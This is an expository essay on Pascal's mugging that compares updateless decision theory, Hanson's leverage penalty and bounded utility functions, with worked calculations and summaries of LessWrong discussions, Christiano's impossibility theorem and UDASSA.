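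### The 2015 calculation

In the 2015 discussion of *Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?*, the commenter who brought up pi then applied this reasoning to the stranger's original threat. The post had suggested that a person's own utility is bounded, since anyone can be only so happy or sad, and that this might explain why the threat fails to motivate. It also pointed out that the stranger could make the question purely moral by threatening to punch someone else in the face unless he gets his way. The commenter agreed that a limit on one's own utility might not help with that version, and offered a calculation instead.

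The calculation assumes that 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, which is much more plausible than the stranger having power over so many people. The commenter puts the probability that any agent has such power and uses it to make bizarre threats at 10^−20, and the probability that a random person meets a false claimant at about 10^−6. If everyone who hears the threat pays, 3↑↑↑↑3/10^6 people lose five dollars each. If everyone refuses, the expected number of people harmed is 3↑↑↑↑3/10^20.

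The first number is 10^14 times the second. Paying is therefore right only if the harm averted for each person is more than 10^14 times as bad as losing five dollars, which is equivalent to losing more than $500 trillion. The commenter thought probably nothing one could do to a person matters that much. A life valued at $10 million falls short of that threshold by a factor of 50 million. Even a century of torture, valued at $1 billion a day, comes to only about $37 trillion.

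Every probability in this calculation is far larger than 1/3↑↑↑↑3. An agent can regard 10^−20 as an ordinary small probability and use the same figure no matter how many people the stranger mentions.

The stranger might respond by offering one person a moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as a normal good experience, instead of offering to save 3↑↑↑3 lives. This raises v but not S, so the number no longer cancels. The natural reply is to measure the size of the universe by its resources, such as matter or computing power, rather than by its population. If a more intense experience takes a proportionately larger brain or computer, a universe with enough resources for the stranger's offer also has enough for a vast number of ordinary people. But the cancellation would fail if intensity could grow without using more resources.

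### When the long shot still wins

Because of the cancellation, the stranger gains nothing by naming a larger number, but refusing is still right only if p is small enough compared with d. If the choice is between five dollars and lives worth $10 million each, p must be less than d divided by two million. If one person in a million hears the story, the threshold for p is 5 × 10^−13. The 2015 figure of 10^−20 and the 1 in 10^16 that Pascal gives his mugger in Bostrom's dialogue are both well below this. At p = 10^−12, paying would be twice as good as refusing, in a universe of any size.

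The argument doesn't fix these probabilities. If p exceeds d and a pivotal position offers each person more than each instance would give up, the agent should take the long shot. For a rare choice, d may be very small.

A stranger should not be able to exploit this by making the encounter unusual. Suppose he says something so peculiar that only one person in 10^15 ever hears it, so the density d is 10^−15. If p stayed at 10^−20, a policy of paying would be 20 times as good as refusing. But p should fall too, because a genuine stranger is no more likely than a false one to choose those words. If the words make d a billion times smaller, they also make p a billion times smaller. A detail favours paying only if it is more common among genuine strangers than among false ones, in which case it is ordinary evidence that the stranger is genuine.

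The money might also have some enormous effect if the passer-by keeps it. A literal mugger who promises magical rewards claims both that such rewards are possible and that paying him is a better way to get them than any other use of the money. The first claim is hard to rule out with enough confidence to offset the size of the rewards, but the second is easy to doubt, since the same five dollars could help reduce the risk of human extinction, and the survivors' descendants might one day find a way to reach far larger resources. If q is the probability that keeping the money leads to a gain on the scale the stranger promises, refusing is better when du + qv is greater than pv. When q is at least as large as p, this holds even if the passer-by has no other instances.

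*Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* makes a related point about a stranger with unlimited computing power. The 3↑↑↑↑3 people he threatens would be insignificant beside the 3↑↑↑↑↑3 people someone could simulate in paradise by outwitting him and taking over his machine. Success is very unlikely, but its probability doesn't fall as the number of people rises. The post concludes that paying him and carrying on as before can't be the best policy, because if he is lying it's a mistake, and if he isn't it's trivial compared with the other options. In the LessWrong debate, the participant who made the sandwich argument suggested, more practically, keeping one's options open, finding out what is going on and staying sane.

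### People who are affected but never asked

The 2015 calculation assumes that the people the stranger threatens come from the same population as the people he approaches. The post's writer objected that the stranger could claim the two populations are separate. For example, he could say that all the potential victims live in a sealed simulation where nobody meets a stranger or has five dollars to give.

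Let A be the number of people who might face the choice and M the number of people whose fate is at stake. Refusing is now worth dAu and paying is worth pMv, so refusing is better only when

du > pv × M/A.

With A fixed at 10 billion, the earlier figures give only 10,000 instances, who keep $50,000 between them. If M is 10^30, a policy of paying is worth $10^17. The size no longer cancels, so the stranger can raise this value further by naming a larger M.

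*The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* notes the same gap in a proposal that combines Solomonoff's prior with the self-sampling assumption. The proposal requires moral worth to be tied to agency, because otherwise one could construct hypotheses with huge numbers of beings whose welfare matters but who make no decisions. The defender of the sandwich argument accepted that some version of it depends on a necessary relationship between moral value and agency, which he found plausible but not obvious.

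A weaker assumption may be enough. A universe with room for M people who never choose anything also has room for M people who do. Let r be the probability that a universe of this size contains decision-makers at the ordinary density. A policy of refusing is then worth at least rdMu. M cancels again, so the condition becomes rdu > pv. Refusing was 50 million times better in the original example, so it remains better as long as r is above 1 in 50 million. UDT counts the instances in every universe on its list, so the possibility of these decision-makers is enough to offset the stranger's victims, even if the passer-by doesn't live in such a universe.

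*New Pascal's Mugging idea for potential solution* gives a reason to think that large ordinary universes are not too improbable. If describing a universe takes N bits, describing two identical copies of it takes only slightly more, N + c. One further bit is enough for four copies, and X further bits are enough for R copies, where R is the largest number that X bits can specify. Suppose the stranger's story is a billion times less likely than the ordinary explanation, which corresponds to about 30 extra bits. If c is small, the story is about as likely as an ordinary universe that exists in the largest number of copies that 30 bits can specify. The post guesses that this number is far larger than 3↑↑↑↑3.

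Commenters questioned the 30-bit figure. A 30-bit number in ordinary binary is at most about a billion. A language with up-arrow notation can express much larger numbers, but the description has to include the rules for reading that notation, so c grows. The post's writer conceded that the argument might work only when the stranger's story is improbable enough to leave more than 30 bits available. The billion-to-one ratio was also arbitrary. The basic comparison is still sound. If a short phrase can put 3↑↑↑↑3 people at the stranger's mercy, a similarly short phrase can put a similar number of people in ordinary circumstances.

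### A stranger who approaches only one person

The commenter who made the 2015 calculation was not sure that it had avoided tiny probabilities. The calculation implicitly gives a probability of less than 1/3↑↑↑↑3 to the hypothesis that there is just one genuine stranger in the universe and that he approaches the person doing the calculation. The commenter noticed this and said that it needed more thought.

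The probability that a genuine stranger exists is 10^−20, and if he is equally likely to approach any of 3↑↑↑↑3 people, the probability that he approaches a particular person is only 10^−20/3↑↑↑↑3. Choosing a policy does not require this number, because whoever he approaches will follow the policy. But an agent that first estimated how likely it was to be the person approached would need the number, and might reasonably wonder what justifies so much confidence that it is not that person.

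Part of the answer is that the stranger approaches only one person, so people's probabilities of being that person cannot total more than 1. If everyone's probability were at least 10^−40, the universe could contain no more than 10^40 people. In a universe of 3↑↑↑↑3 people, almost everyone must therefore have a probability far below 10^−40, although a small minority could have a much higher one.

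The passer-by could still belong to the minority. A complexity prior gives more weight to people with short descriptions, such as the first person in the universe to meet a stranger of this kind. For someone with such a description, p could be unusually high compared with d, and paying might be right. Most people who hear a stranger's story on an ordinary street have no evidence that such a description fits them. The leverage penalty raises the more general question of whether a prior should penalise claims of unique influence.

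### Mistaken dreamers

The LessWrong debate extended the argument to people who come to believe they occupy a pivotal position without a stranger telling them so. The participant who doubted the argument had asked how anyone could learn that 3↑↑↑3 happy people depended on their choice. The defender replied that people could learn it by the same kind of reasoning that has already led some people to think that 10^100 future people depend on what happens now. In a large universe, it might be quite easy to conclude that the welfare of 3↑↑↑3 potential people depends on a few pivotal events.

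If so, a great many people will reach that conclusion by mistake. Some of these "dreamers" will be wrong about the pivotal events themselves, and others will be right about the events but wrong to think they are taking part in one. The defender suggested there may inevitably be roughly 3↑↑↑3 dreamers. A person who knows this may still find that the small chance of really being pivotal dominates an expected-value calculation for that person alone.

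An agent choosing a policy must also count what the dreamers lose. Each dreamer gives up something to act on the mistaken belief, and there are so many of them that their combined losses are comparable in scale to the consequences of the pivotal event. The pivotal event therefore dominates the decision only if there is normal evidence that the present moment is pivotal. The defender called this "adding up to normality" and thought it needed much weaker assumptions than a strong leverage penalty.

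The formula shows how much evidence would make paying as good as refusing. In the original example, refusing was 50 million times better than paying. Suppose the passer-by sees something that every genuine stranger would display but only one in 50 million false ones could fake. The number of mistaken payers falls by a factor of 50 million, while the chance of meeting a genuine stranger stays the same, so the two policies are equally good. This evidence, about 26 bits, would be just as persuasive if the stranger had mentioned 3↑↑↑↑↑3 people. By contrast, someone who started with a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 would need more bits of evidence than a lifetime of observation could supply.

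The discussion of *Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* gives one reason to expect dreamers in any large universe. The post imagined a device that picks a random number between 0 and 3↑↑↑↑3 and shows a 7. It argued that the observer should accept the 7, even though its prior probability was only about 1/3↑↑↑↑3, because extraordinary evidence can outweigh so low a prior. A commenter replied that random noise in the senses or brain might also produce anything a person could observe. Every possible experience, however strange, therefore has a minimum probability far above 1/3↑↑↑↑3, so someone who seems to see such a device should suspect an error in perception, memory or reasoning.

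For the same reason, the density of people with false evidence of being pivotal cannot fall to zero as the universe grows. If an experience takes b bits to specify, noise alone will produce it with a density of at least about 2^−b. But a very rich experience may take billions of bits, making this minimum density so low that p could easily exceed it. So although a large enough universe is guaranteed to contain dreamers, their losses may be too small to offset a genuine pivotal event.

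### Larger universes without end

All these comparisons are between a universe containing genuine strangers and another of the same size. *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* drops that restriction. It considers an agent whose utility is proportional to the number of people and the value of their lives, and expresses the calculation in terms of copies of the agent.

The first hypothesis is that a genuine stranger controls the fate of 3↑↑↑3 copies, which favours paying. The second is that there are 3↑↑↑3 copies and no genuine strangers, and that roughly one copy in 10^10 meets an impostor. This is much more likely, and the impostors' victims lose five dollars each if they pay, so refusing is now better. The third is that there are (3↑↑↑3)² copies, of whom 3↑↑↑3 meet genuine strangers, each in control of 3↑↑↑3 others. This puts (3↑↑↑3)² lives at stake, so paying is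 better again. Adding a universe with (3↑↑↑3)² copies and only impostors makes refusing better, adding one with (3↑↑↑3)³ copies and genuine strangers makes paying better, and so on forever.

The post compares this to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … adds up to 0 or 1, where the answer depends on how one groups the terms. If the agent groups universes by size, refusing is better in every group, because du is greater than pv. But it could instead pair each universe of impostors with the next larger universe of genuine strangers. Paying is then better in every pair, because the larger universe has 3↑↑↑3 times as many lives at stake and takes only a little longer to describe. Paying is also better in the first universe of genuine strangers, which is left unpaired.

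One response is to compare policies without adding up their values. *New Pascal’s Mugging idea for potential solution* considers two actions whose expected utilities are both infinite, and suggests that the first is surely better because it does better than the second in every possible world. A commenter answered with an example. Suppose the contributions to one option's expected utility are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and the contributions to the other's are 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on. The second option seems better at every step. But if its contributions are moved along by two places, they become 0, 0, 2, 3 and so on, and the first option seems better at every step, even though the move doesn't change what the sum adds up.

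The post's writer replied that the actions should be compared world by world, without moving contributions between worlds. That rule is reasonable when one action is better in every world. But paying is better in the worlds with genuine strangers, as the writer nearly conceded, so the rule cannot decide between paying and refusing. The weaker suggestion, that refusing is better across every set of worlds that includes all the simpler ones, still depends on a particular ordering of the worlds.

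Asking about probability instead does not help either. Under the self-indication assumption, the probability that a stranger is honest is the expected number of people who meet honest strangers divided by the expected number who meet any stranger with such a story. *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* points out that if the expected population is infinite, this ratio is infinity divided by infinity. The self-sampling assumption can give a definite answer of about 1/3↑↑↑3, given a suitable reference class, but it does not match the updateless choices of an agent that values the total.

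Some readers of an earlier post in the same series had concluded the opposite, that they should pay. The later post rejects this too. Paying can come out ahead in a calculation limited to a few salient outcomes, but refusing comes out ahead under a different selection, and the agent's values don't determine which selection to use. On this view, an agent with strictly proportional values can't have a coherent preference about the stranger's offer.

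The defender of the sandwich argument had already limited it to utilities that are very large but bounded, and had said that no argument works if they are unbounded. With a bound, the argument need not assume that a universe twice as large is twice as important. Let f(S) be the importance of a universe of size S, and suppose that, within each universe, importance is proportional to the share of it that a choice affects. Refusing is then worth duf(S) and paying is worth pvf(S), so f(S) cancels just as S did. If f(S) has a maximum, the sum over all possible universes is finite and does not depend on how the agent groups the terms.

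## The argument for a prior penalty on great influence

Hanson's leverage penalty is meant for someone who evaluates only their own action and so needs to know how likely they are to be the person approached by a stranger who is telling the truth. In the discussion after *Pascal's Mugging* in 2007, he suggested that outcomes in which many people suffer should have little correlation with what any random person claims they can cause. Yudkowsky agreed, because 3↑↑↑↑3 people can't all have sole control over one another's existence. The stranger might say that his victims are unlike the passer-by and know they are powerless, but in a world where anyone uses such power, nearly everybody is subject to it.

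According to LessWrong's reference entry on *Pascal's Mugging*, only one person in 3↑↑↑↑3 can hold a unique position of power over that many others, so the prior probability of holding it should fall roughly in proportion to the rise in stakes.

### Counting the people in charge

*Pascal's Muggle* makes the counting more careful. People rarely decide anything alone, so Yudkowsky allows up to 10 people to share responsibility for an event, and up to 10 such events to determine one person's fate. At most 100 people can then be responsible for any given person, so a population of N contains at most 100N pairs of a responsible person and a dependent one. Someone responsible for X people accounts for X of these pairs, so at most 100N/X people can have that much responsibility. A randomly chosen person therefore has at most a 100/X chance of being one of them.

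The argument also works for points in a finite causal network instead of people. It therefore covers a stranger who offers the passer-by one life of 3↑↑↑3 years instead of 3↑↑↑3 separate lives, because only a tiny share of the moments in such a life come early enough to determine what happens in all the rest.

Yudkowsky then applies the penalty to humanity. He supposes that there are no aliens and that, if all goes well, our descendants will turn the galaxies they can reach into roughly 10^80 centuries of life. About 10^11 humans have lived so far, each for a century or less. If they all share responsibility for that future, and each future life depends on 10 events of similar importance, the prior probability of being in their position is 10^11 × 10 ÷ 10^80, or 10^−68.

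Overcoming a prior of 10^−68 takes about 226 bits of evidence, and Yudkowsky thinks looking around a room provides that much. Only 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries belong to people who find themselves in organic bodies on Earth, so experiences unique to those people favour being one of them by 10^69 to 1. The eyes send the brain about a megabit per second, or 226 bits in less than a thousandth of a second. A commenter warned against treating bits of sensory data as bits of evidence. Data counts as evidence only to the extent that it would be less likely on another hypothesis, so Yudkowsky's figure depends on very few people in the far future having experiences like ours.

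Most of the improbability comes from being on Earth at this time. If 10,000 people make a major contribution to preventing human extinction, being one of them adds a factor of only 10^7 to the improbability. Yudkowsky therefore rejects the idea that the penalty requires modesty. If a person dismisses all evidence of their own importance because deluded people have similar evidence, then by the same reasoning they should doubt that they live on Earth.

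### The muggle problem

The penalty works less well when the stranger offers to save a googolplex lives. In Yudkowsky's story, the passer-by gives his claim a prior probability of one in a googolplex and refuses. The stranger's clothes then turn into robes full of tiny galaxies, a gap opens in the sky, and people in the next street scream. The passer-by still refuses, because overcoming the prior would take about a googol bits of evidence, more than any experience can contain. Yudkowsky calls such a person Pascal's muggle, after the word for people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

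He puts the strongest evidence a brain could receive in a century at no more than 10^(10^26) to 1, assuming it receives a megabit of data per second and each bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error. Those assumptions actually give a limit closer to 10^(4 × 10^16) to 1, but even his much higher figure is negligible beside a googolplex, let alone 3↑↑↑3.

The problem also arises without a stranger who has a reason to lie. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist who finds simple equations for dark energy that fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. A colleague works out that, if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run computations supporting a googolplex people, who will never exist if humanity destroys itself first. Even someone with one ten-trillionth of the responsibility for that future would affect far more people than the penalty allows, so the colleague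 concludes that the equations must be wrong.

Bayesian updating offers a partial repair. Suppose the passer-by starts with a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 that the stranger can save 3↑↑↑3 lives and will do so if paid. The gap in the sky is a billion times as likely if he is telling the truth, so the probability rises to 10^9/3↑↑↑3. The expected value of paying is now

(10^9/3↑↑↑3) × 3↑↑↑3 = 10^9 lives,

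and the passer-by hands over the five dollars. The result would be the same if the stranger had promised 3↑↑↑4 lives. The offer's importance depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the number he names.

This is better than ignoring the sky, but the passer-by pays while almost perfectly certain that the money will do no good. Yudkowsky found the reasoning suspiciously clever. He would rather refuse at first and, if the sky really opened, conclude that the original prior had been a mistake. A person with well-calibrated beliefs should hardly ever see evidence of 10^10 to 1 for something they had given a probability of 10^−100. If it happens, an error in the prior is a better explanation than extraordinary luck. But he holds that only real evidence can justify such a revision, so the stranger can't get the money by asking the passer-by to imagine the sky opening.

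### Why complexity still matters

Without a complexity penalty, the leverage penalty still makes the stranger's offer worth accepting, even when he has no evidence. A 1/3↑↑↑3 chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 lives saves one life on average, which is cheap at five dollars. In another of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the passer-by bargains the stranger down to 3↑↑↑3/500 lives for a penny. The smaller promise is 500 times as probable, so it also saves one life on average. There is a similar hypothesis for every possible number of lives, and each adds one expected life, so the sum is still infinite.

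Suppose instead that a hypothesis taking K bits to describe also gets the usual complexity penalty. If it puts X lives at stake, it contributes

2^−K × (1/X) × X = 2^−K

lives. The sum of 2^−K over all hypotheses is at most 1, provided that no complete description is the beginning of another, so the total is finite. If the stranger's story takes 30 bits, his unsupported offer is worth about a billionth of a life, or roughly a cent if a life is worth $10 million. After the sky opens, it is worth about one life instead of a billion.

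One commenter wondered whether the leverage penalty was needed at all, since the probabilities of all possible population sizes must add up to 1 and so must eventually fall faster than 1/N. This is true of large numbers in general, but a complexity prior makes exceptions for the few with short descriptions. It can give 3↑↑↑3 a probability far above 1/3↑↑↑3 and still add up to 1. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* proposes reducing the probability directly, with a prior that falls in proportion to the size of the promise and so limits what an agent can lose.

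### The penalty and the updateless calculation

The leverage penalty and UDT often recommend the same choice. In the earlier example, one person in a million hears the stranger's story, the probability that one of them is pivotal is 10^−20, and each life is worth $10 million. A UDT agent multiplies the five dollars by the number of instances. An agent with a leverage penalty divides 10^−20 by that number to find the chance that it is the pivotal instance, and counts only its own five dollars.

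| People in the universe | Chance that a given instance is pivotal | Value at stake | Expected gain from paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 10^−26 | $10^19 | $10^−7 |
| 10^30 | 10^−44 | $10^37 | $10^−7 |

The gain is a ten-millionth of a dollar in both universes, so keeping five dollars is 50 million times better, as in the updateless calculation. Either agent would need the same evidence to change its mind.

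UDT and the leverage penalty differ when the people at stake never face the choice themselves, like the victims in the sealed simulation. A UDT agent can offset those victims only with decision-makers in other possible universes. The leverage penalty counts the victims directly, because a randomly chosen person would almost certainly be one of them. This requires the passer-by to accept that they could have been any of those people, an assumption about self-location that UDT doesn't make.

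They also differ about humanity's future. The 226 bits in Yudkowsky's example distinguish people on Earth from later inhabitants of the same universe, but not that universe from one where humanity soon dies out, since a room on Earth looks the same in both. A commenter on the original 2007 post noticed that adding Hanson's idea to Solomonoff's prior would mean accepting Brandon Carter's Doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in history that few people are likely to come after us.

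Suppose that two futures have equal prior probabilities. In one, the 10^11 people who have lived so far are the only people who ever will. In the other, 10^80 more will live if those 10^11 people make some sacrifice. In the larger future, someone who might have been any of these people has only about a 10^−69 chance of being among the first 10^11. Once they learn that they are among the first 10^11, they consider the larger future about 10^69 times less likely than the smaller one. The sacrifice then saves an expected 10^11 lives, or about one for each person who makes it. A UDT agent that values total welfare keeps the probability of the larger future at 1/2 and expects the sacrifice to save 5 × 10^79 lives. It will refuse only if people elsewhere who make the same sacrifice by mistake suffer losses on that scale.

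### Simulations run in series

Hanson's counting assumes that people with enormous influence are rare. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* described a stranger who runs simulations of human civilisation one after another and makes an offer to a few people in each. For five dollars, he will keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. If one person in a billion gets such an offer, the penalty for being one of them is only a factor of a billion, but accepting it prevents a googolplex specks.

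The story becomes much less plausible once the specks are added up. If a fraction f of the people in each simulation refuse, then after the series has run long enough, the average person receives f times a googolplex specks. Even if f is one in a billion, that is far too many for an ordinary life of about three billion seconds. Making the offers rare enough would avoid this, but the penalty would again be on the order of a googolplex. Giving everyone an unimaginably long life would also avoid it, but then ordinary choices may also have enormous consequences. The penalty therefore survives the objection if there is a limit to how much can happen to one person.

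Another commenter asked about bystanders who overhear the stranger. If they have no influence of their own, they might seem free to believe him even though the passer-by cannot. Two people with the same evidence would then disagree about whether he is honest. However, standing next to a pivotal person is nearly as unusual as being one. If 100 people are in the street, a random person is at most 100 times as likely to be in the crowd as to be the passer-by, and a factor of 100 is negligible compared with 3↑↑↑3.

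### Should values limit what physics can be true?

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had patched the problem instead of solving it. One commenter argued that if a theory of probability and a theory of choice together lead to absurd results, at least one of them is wrong and needs replacing. Another asked why decision theory should be allowed to restrict physical models. A third pointed out that the restriction depended on values as well, and that there was no reason to expect evolved human values to make sense of saving 3↑↑↑3 people. On this view, a probability should describe the world as accurately as possible, and nobody should lower it because the resulting choices look bad.

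Yudkowsky replied by describing a world in which the combined penalty would be correct, to show that the two penalties are consistent with each other. In this version of Tegmark's fourth level, each universe receives a quantity of reality that depends on the length of its program. This quantity is divided among all the points in the universe's causal network, so each point in a universe with 3↑↑↑3 of them gets only 1/3↑↑↑3 of that universe's total. He called the quantity "magical reality fluid" to show how confused he was about it, and he admitted that the arrangement still felt rather unnatural.

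The charge is strongest against the argument that probabilities must fall with influence because expected utilities would otherwise fail to converge. The failure to converge is a reason to want smaller probabilities, and an agent could equally well avoid it by changing its values. Hanson's counting argument is better because it holds in any finite population, whatever anyone cares about. But it concerns the position of a random member of that population, so to reject the dark energy equations, the physicist's colleague must also assume that he could have been any of the googolplex people the equations allow for. Someone who reasons by the self-indication assumption would deny that this counts against the equations, because a universe with more people also offers more chances to exist.

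### Is the penalty the real reason for refusing?

In December 2017, a critic on LessWrong argued that Yudkowsky needed the penalty only because he took value to be proportional to the number of lives. The critic called this the linear utility hypothesis and tested it on a choice with ordinary probabilities. Humanity can have a guaranteed future of 10^100 long and happy lives, or a 10% chance of 10^102 such lives and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has ten times the expected number of lives, yet the critic thought almost everyone would call it crazy. One reader, however, said he would tentatively take it.

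A leverage penalty cannot explain a preference for the certain future, since nobody doubts the 10%. A participant in a later LessWrong debate about unbounded utilities similarly argued that the penalty makes sense as a reason to doubt that one's own decisions will have a gigantic impact, but not as a way to compare the values of whole universes.

The critic also doubted that people who invoke the penalty believe the probabilities it gives them. Suppose that, after opening the sky, the stranger says that if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, some other unlikely claim is also true. Most people would consider betting on that claim at good odds, but someone who still thought the chance he was honest was only 10^9/3↑↑↑3 would ignore the tip. The example is suggestive but not decisive, because someone who can open the sky may well have inside information even if he is lying about the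 lives.

A stronger objection concerns Yudkowsky's refusal to learn from imagined evidence. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10^−12 chance of seeing the sky open and, if it did, would give the stranger a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling the truth. The rules of probability then require the person to give him at least a 10^−15 chance now. Yudkowsky replied that people have limited computing power and can't foresee everything their beliefs imply. The critic answered that someone who has just worked through the thought experiment has foreseen this implication. A person who gave the stranger a chance of 1/3↑↑↑3 would have to believe that the probability of ever being justified in raising it to 10^−15 is at most 10^15/3↑↑↑3. The objection works against anyone who can say in advance what evidence would change their mind.

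If value is proportional to the number of lives, a probability of 10^−15 is not nearly small enough to offset 3↑↑↑3 lives. The critic concluded that people refuse because their utility is bounded, and found support in Yudkowsky's unease about paying for a 10^9/3↑↑↑3 chance of doing any good. An agent with linear values would gladly pay. An agent's utility is bounded if there is some probability so small that the agent wouldn't give up five dollars for it, whatever the prize.

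Finally, the critic argued that an ideal agent with linear values couldn't use the penalty, because it should follow UDT. Consider the hypothesis that 3↑↑↑3 copies of an agent exist, and that a genuine stranger will approach one particular copy and kill all the others if it refuses. No other copy will experience or hallucinate anything similar. The hypothesis specifies which copy he approaches, so no random selection lowers its prior to 1/3↑↑↑3. Meeting a stranger gives any copy overwhelming evidence against the hypothesis, but a UDT agent doesn't reduce the hypothesis's weight. When readers brought up universes full of impostors, the critic responded with the endless series of larger universes in *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*.

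### Paying only after the sky opens

A reply to Yudkowsky two days after the critic's first post tried to do without the penalty. Its writer would refuse the stranger at first, despite putting the chance that he was genuine well above five in a googolplex, and would pay once the sky opened. The writer reasoned that a policy of paying affects who asks. Muggers carry guns because people hand over money to someone with a gun, and they would carry bananas if people also gave money to anyone holding a banana. Likewise, paying people who cite large numbers encourages others to invent them. But opening the sky would cost an impostor far more than five dollars, so paying only after it opens does not reward lying.

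Yudkowsky objected that attracting a few more liars has only an ordinary cost. Without a leverage penalty, even a tiny chance of saving a googolplex lives vastly outweighs that cost. The critic added that nobody in real life makes such claims to get five dollars, and that even if people did, an agent with linear values would keep paying them and raise more money however it could.

The reply's defender answered that people outside the ordinary world would follow the policy too, because others in the stranger's simulations and in the world the stranger comes from reason in the same way. If everyone there had spent their time getting money from one another with such stories, they might never have built the simulations. And not everyone in those worlds can receive a genuine offer. This answers Yudkowsky on the right scale, but it does so by counting the losses of a vast number of linked decision-makers,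 as the updateless calculation does. The defender also conceded that using Bayes' rule properly often produces something much like a leverage penalty, and he allowed himself some inconsistency in his probabilities because of limited computing power.

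## The argument that total value is limited however many copies exist

The leverage penalty lowers the probability of affecting 3↑↑↑3 lives but doesn't change their value. Another response is to deny that value can keep growing in proportion to the number of people. If total value has a limit, the stranger can't raise the stakes past that limit by naming larger numbers. The limit also applies to the combined loss if a vast number of instances each lose five dollars.

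### Why unbounded value leads to a contradiction

De Blanc's proof concerned agents that assign a numerical expected utility to each option. Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, proves that an agent with unbounded values can't avoid the problem by simply preferring some options to others without assigning them numbers. The LessWrong debate in which he defended the sandwich argument took place below this post.

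The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. It makes three assumptions:

- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B while also preferring B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. The agent would swap any of them for an even chance of getting either the next one or a fixed baseline.
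- Dominance: if the agent prefers each lottery on one list to its counterpart on another, it prefers a random draw from the first list to a draw from the second with the same probabilities. The lists may be infinite.

Suppose a lottery saves 0, 1, 3, 9, 27, ... lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, .... The agent prefers an even chance of saving three lives or none to saving one for certain, and it would make a similar swap for every other prize, including swapping the prize of zero for an even chance of saving one life or none. By dominance, it prefers the lottery with all these swaps to the original. After the swaps, the chance of saving one life is half of 1/2, or 1/4, the chance of saving three is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on, while the chance of saving nobody is still 1/2. These are the original probabilities, so the agent prefers the lottery to itself.

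If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker form of dominance is enough for a contradiction. It requires only that a mixture of lotteries is better than some outcome if every lottery in the mixture is better, and worse if every one is worse. Suppose a lottery has outcomes worth 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The outcomes contribute 1/2, −3/4, 9/8, −27/16 and so on to the expected value. If the agent groups them in pairs from the beginning, every pair has a negative expected value, so the lottery is worse than an outcome worth 0. If the agent leaves the first outcome alone and pairs up the rest, the first outcome and every pair have positive expected values, so the lottery is better than an outcome worth 0. The endless series of universes with impostors and genuine strangers has the same structure.

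### Ways to keep unbounded value

Someone who wants to keep unbounded utilities could reject dominance and treat all infinitely good lotteries as incomparable. Christiano finds this unsatisfying, because an agent whose prospects were already infinitely good would then be indifferent to receiving another dollar in every possible world. He thinks ignoring small probabilities is worse, because mixing a few lotteries can push an outcome's probability below the cutoff for being ignored and reverse a preference. Dominance then fails even for finite mixtures.

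In the comments on the post, Nate Soares agreed with the sandwich argument but objected that the proof relies on mixtures of infinitely many lotteries. He argued that an agent's beliefs might include no such mixtures, and that the agent could consider a very long St Petersburg game much less likely than the game's short description suggests. Another commenter made the more general point that unbounded utilities are harmless if extreme outcomes are unlikely enough for expected utility to remain finite, and that a set of lotteries with this property can still contain every finite mixture of its members.

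Christiano agreed that one could reject preferences over arbitrary lotteries, but he thought his actual beliefs about the number of happy people already had the same divergent form as the St Petersburg game. Soares thought this was a good point but was not fully convinced. The objection is logically sound, but, as Soares acknowledged, it requires a prior that falls faster than a complexity prior. Anyone who relies on it therefore needs something like the leverage penalty, or another reason to think that enormous populations are less likely than their simple descriptions would suggest.

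For his own values, Christiano prefers not to treat a universe as proportionally more important as it grows. If two equally simple universes had populations of 10^20 and 10^30, he might care twice as much about the larger one, or hardly any more, but not 10^10 times as much. This means caring less about each life in a larger universe. To make this more intuitive, he suggested that the larger universe could consist of 10^10 copies of the smaller one, which takes little extra information to describe. Soares still found it counterintuitive.

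One simple way to impose a limit is to set the value of N good lives at N/(N + K), where K is a large number, so that the total never exceeds 1. If K is 10^12, each of the first billion lives counts almost equally, but once there are 10^15 lives, another one adds only about a millionth as much as the first. In a 2015 discussion on LessWrong, a participant objected to diminishing value because he wouldn't want an AI to care less about him and his friends just because a billion other people were already doing well.

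### A weight for every observer-moment

UDASSA limits the total in a different way. The name combines the universal distribution (Solomonoff's prior) with the absolute self-selection assumption. Under this assumption, a person should treat their current observer-moment (a single moment of an observer's conscious experience) as a random draw from all observer-moments. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Dai first proposed the idea on a mailing list, and Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011.

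Finney (2005), in *Observer-Moment Measure from Universe Measure*, explains the calculation. One program of n bits generates a universe. A second program of m bits takes the universe as input, finds a particular observer-moment in it and writes out a description of that moment. Together, the programs contribute

2^−(n+m)

to the moment's weight, or measure. The full weight is the sum of the contributions from every pair of programs that produces the same description.

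The second program has to contain the observer's location and instructions for recognising a brain in the universe's raw physical data. Finney estimates that locating a brain-sized region in the visible universe takes about 300 bits. The estimate is reasonable because a sphere with a radius of 4 × 10^26 metres contains about 10^83 such regions, and log₂(10^83) is about 276. He thinks the whole program might take less than 1,000 bits, while a description of the experience itself would take gigabytes.

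This matters because a very short program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually produce the number that encodes any given experience. If the program's full weight went to every experience it produced, people should conclude that they were probably just numbers in a list. But finding the right number requires a second program about as long as the experience's description, so the counting program's contribution to the experience's weight is negligible compared with that of an ordinary physical universe.

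If all locations take about equally many bits to specify, a moment's weight under UDASSA depends on the density of its copies rather than their total number. Specifying one of S locations takes log₂ S bits, so a moment at a single location receives 1/S of the universe's weight, and a moment that occurs at N locations receives N/S. Doubling the number of copies in a universe of fixed size doubles their combined weight, but doubling the size of the universe as well leaves the weight unchanged.

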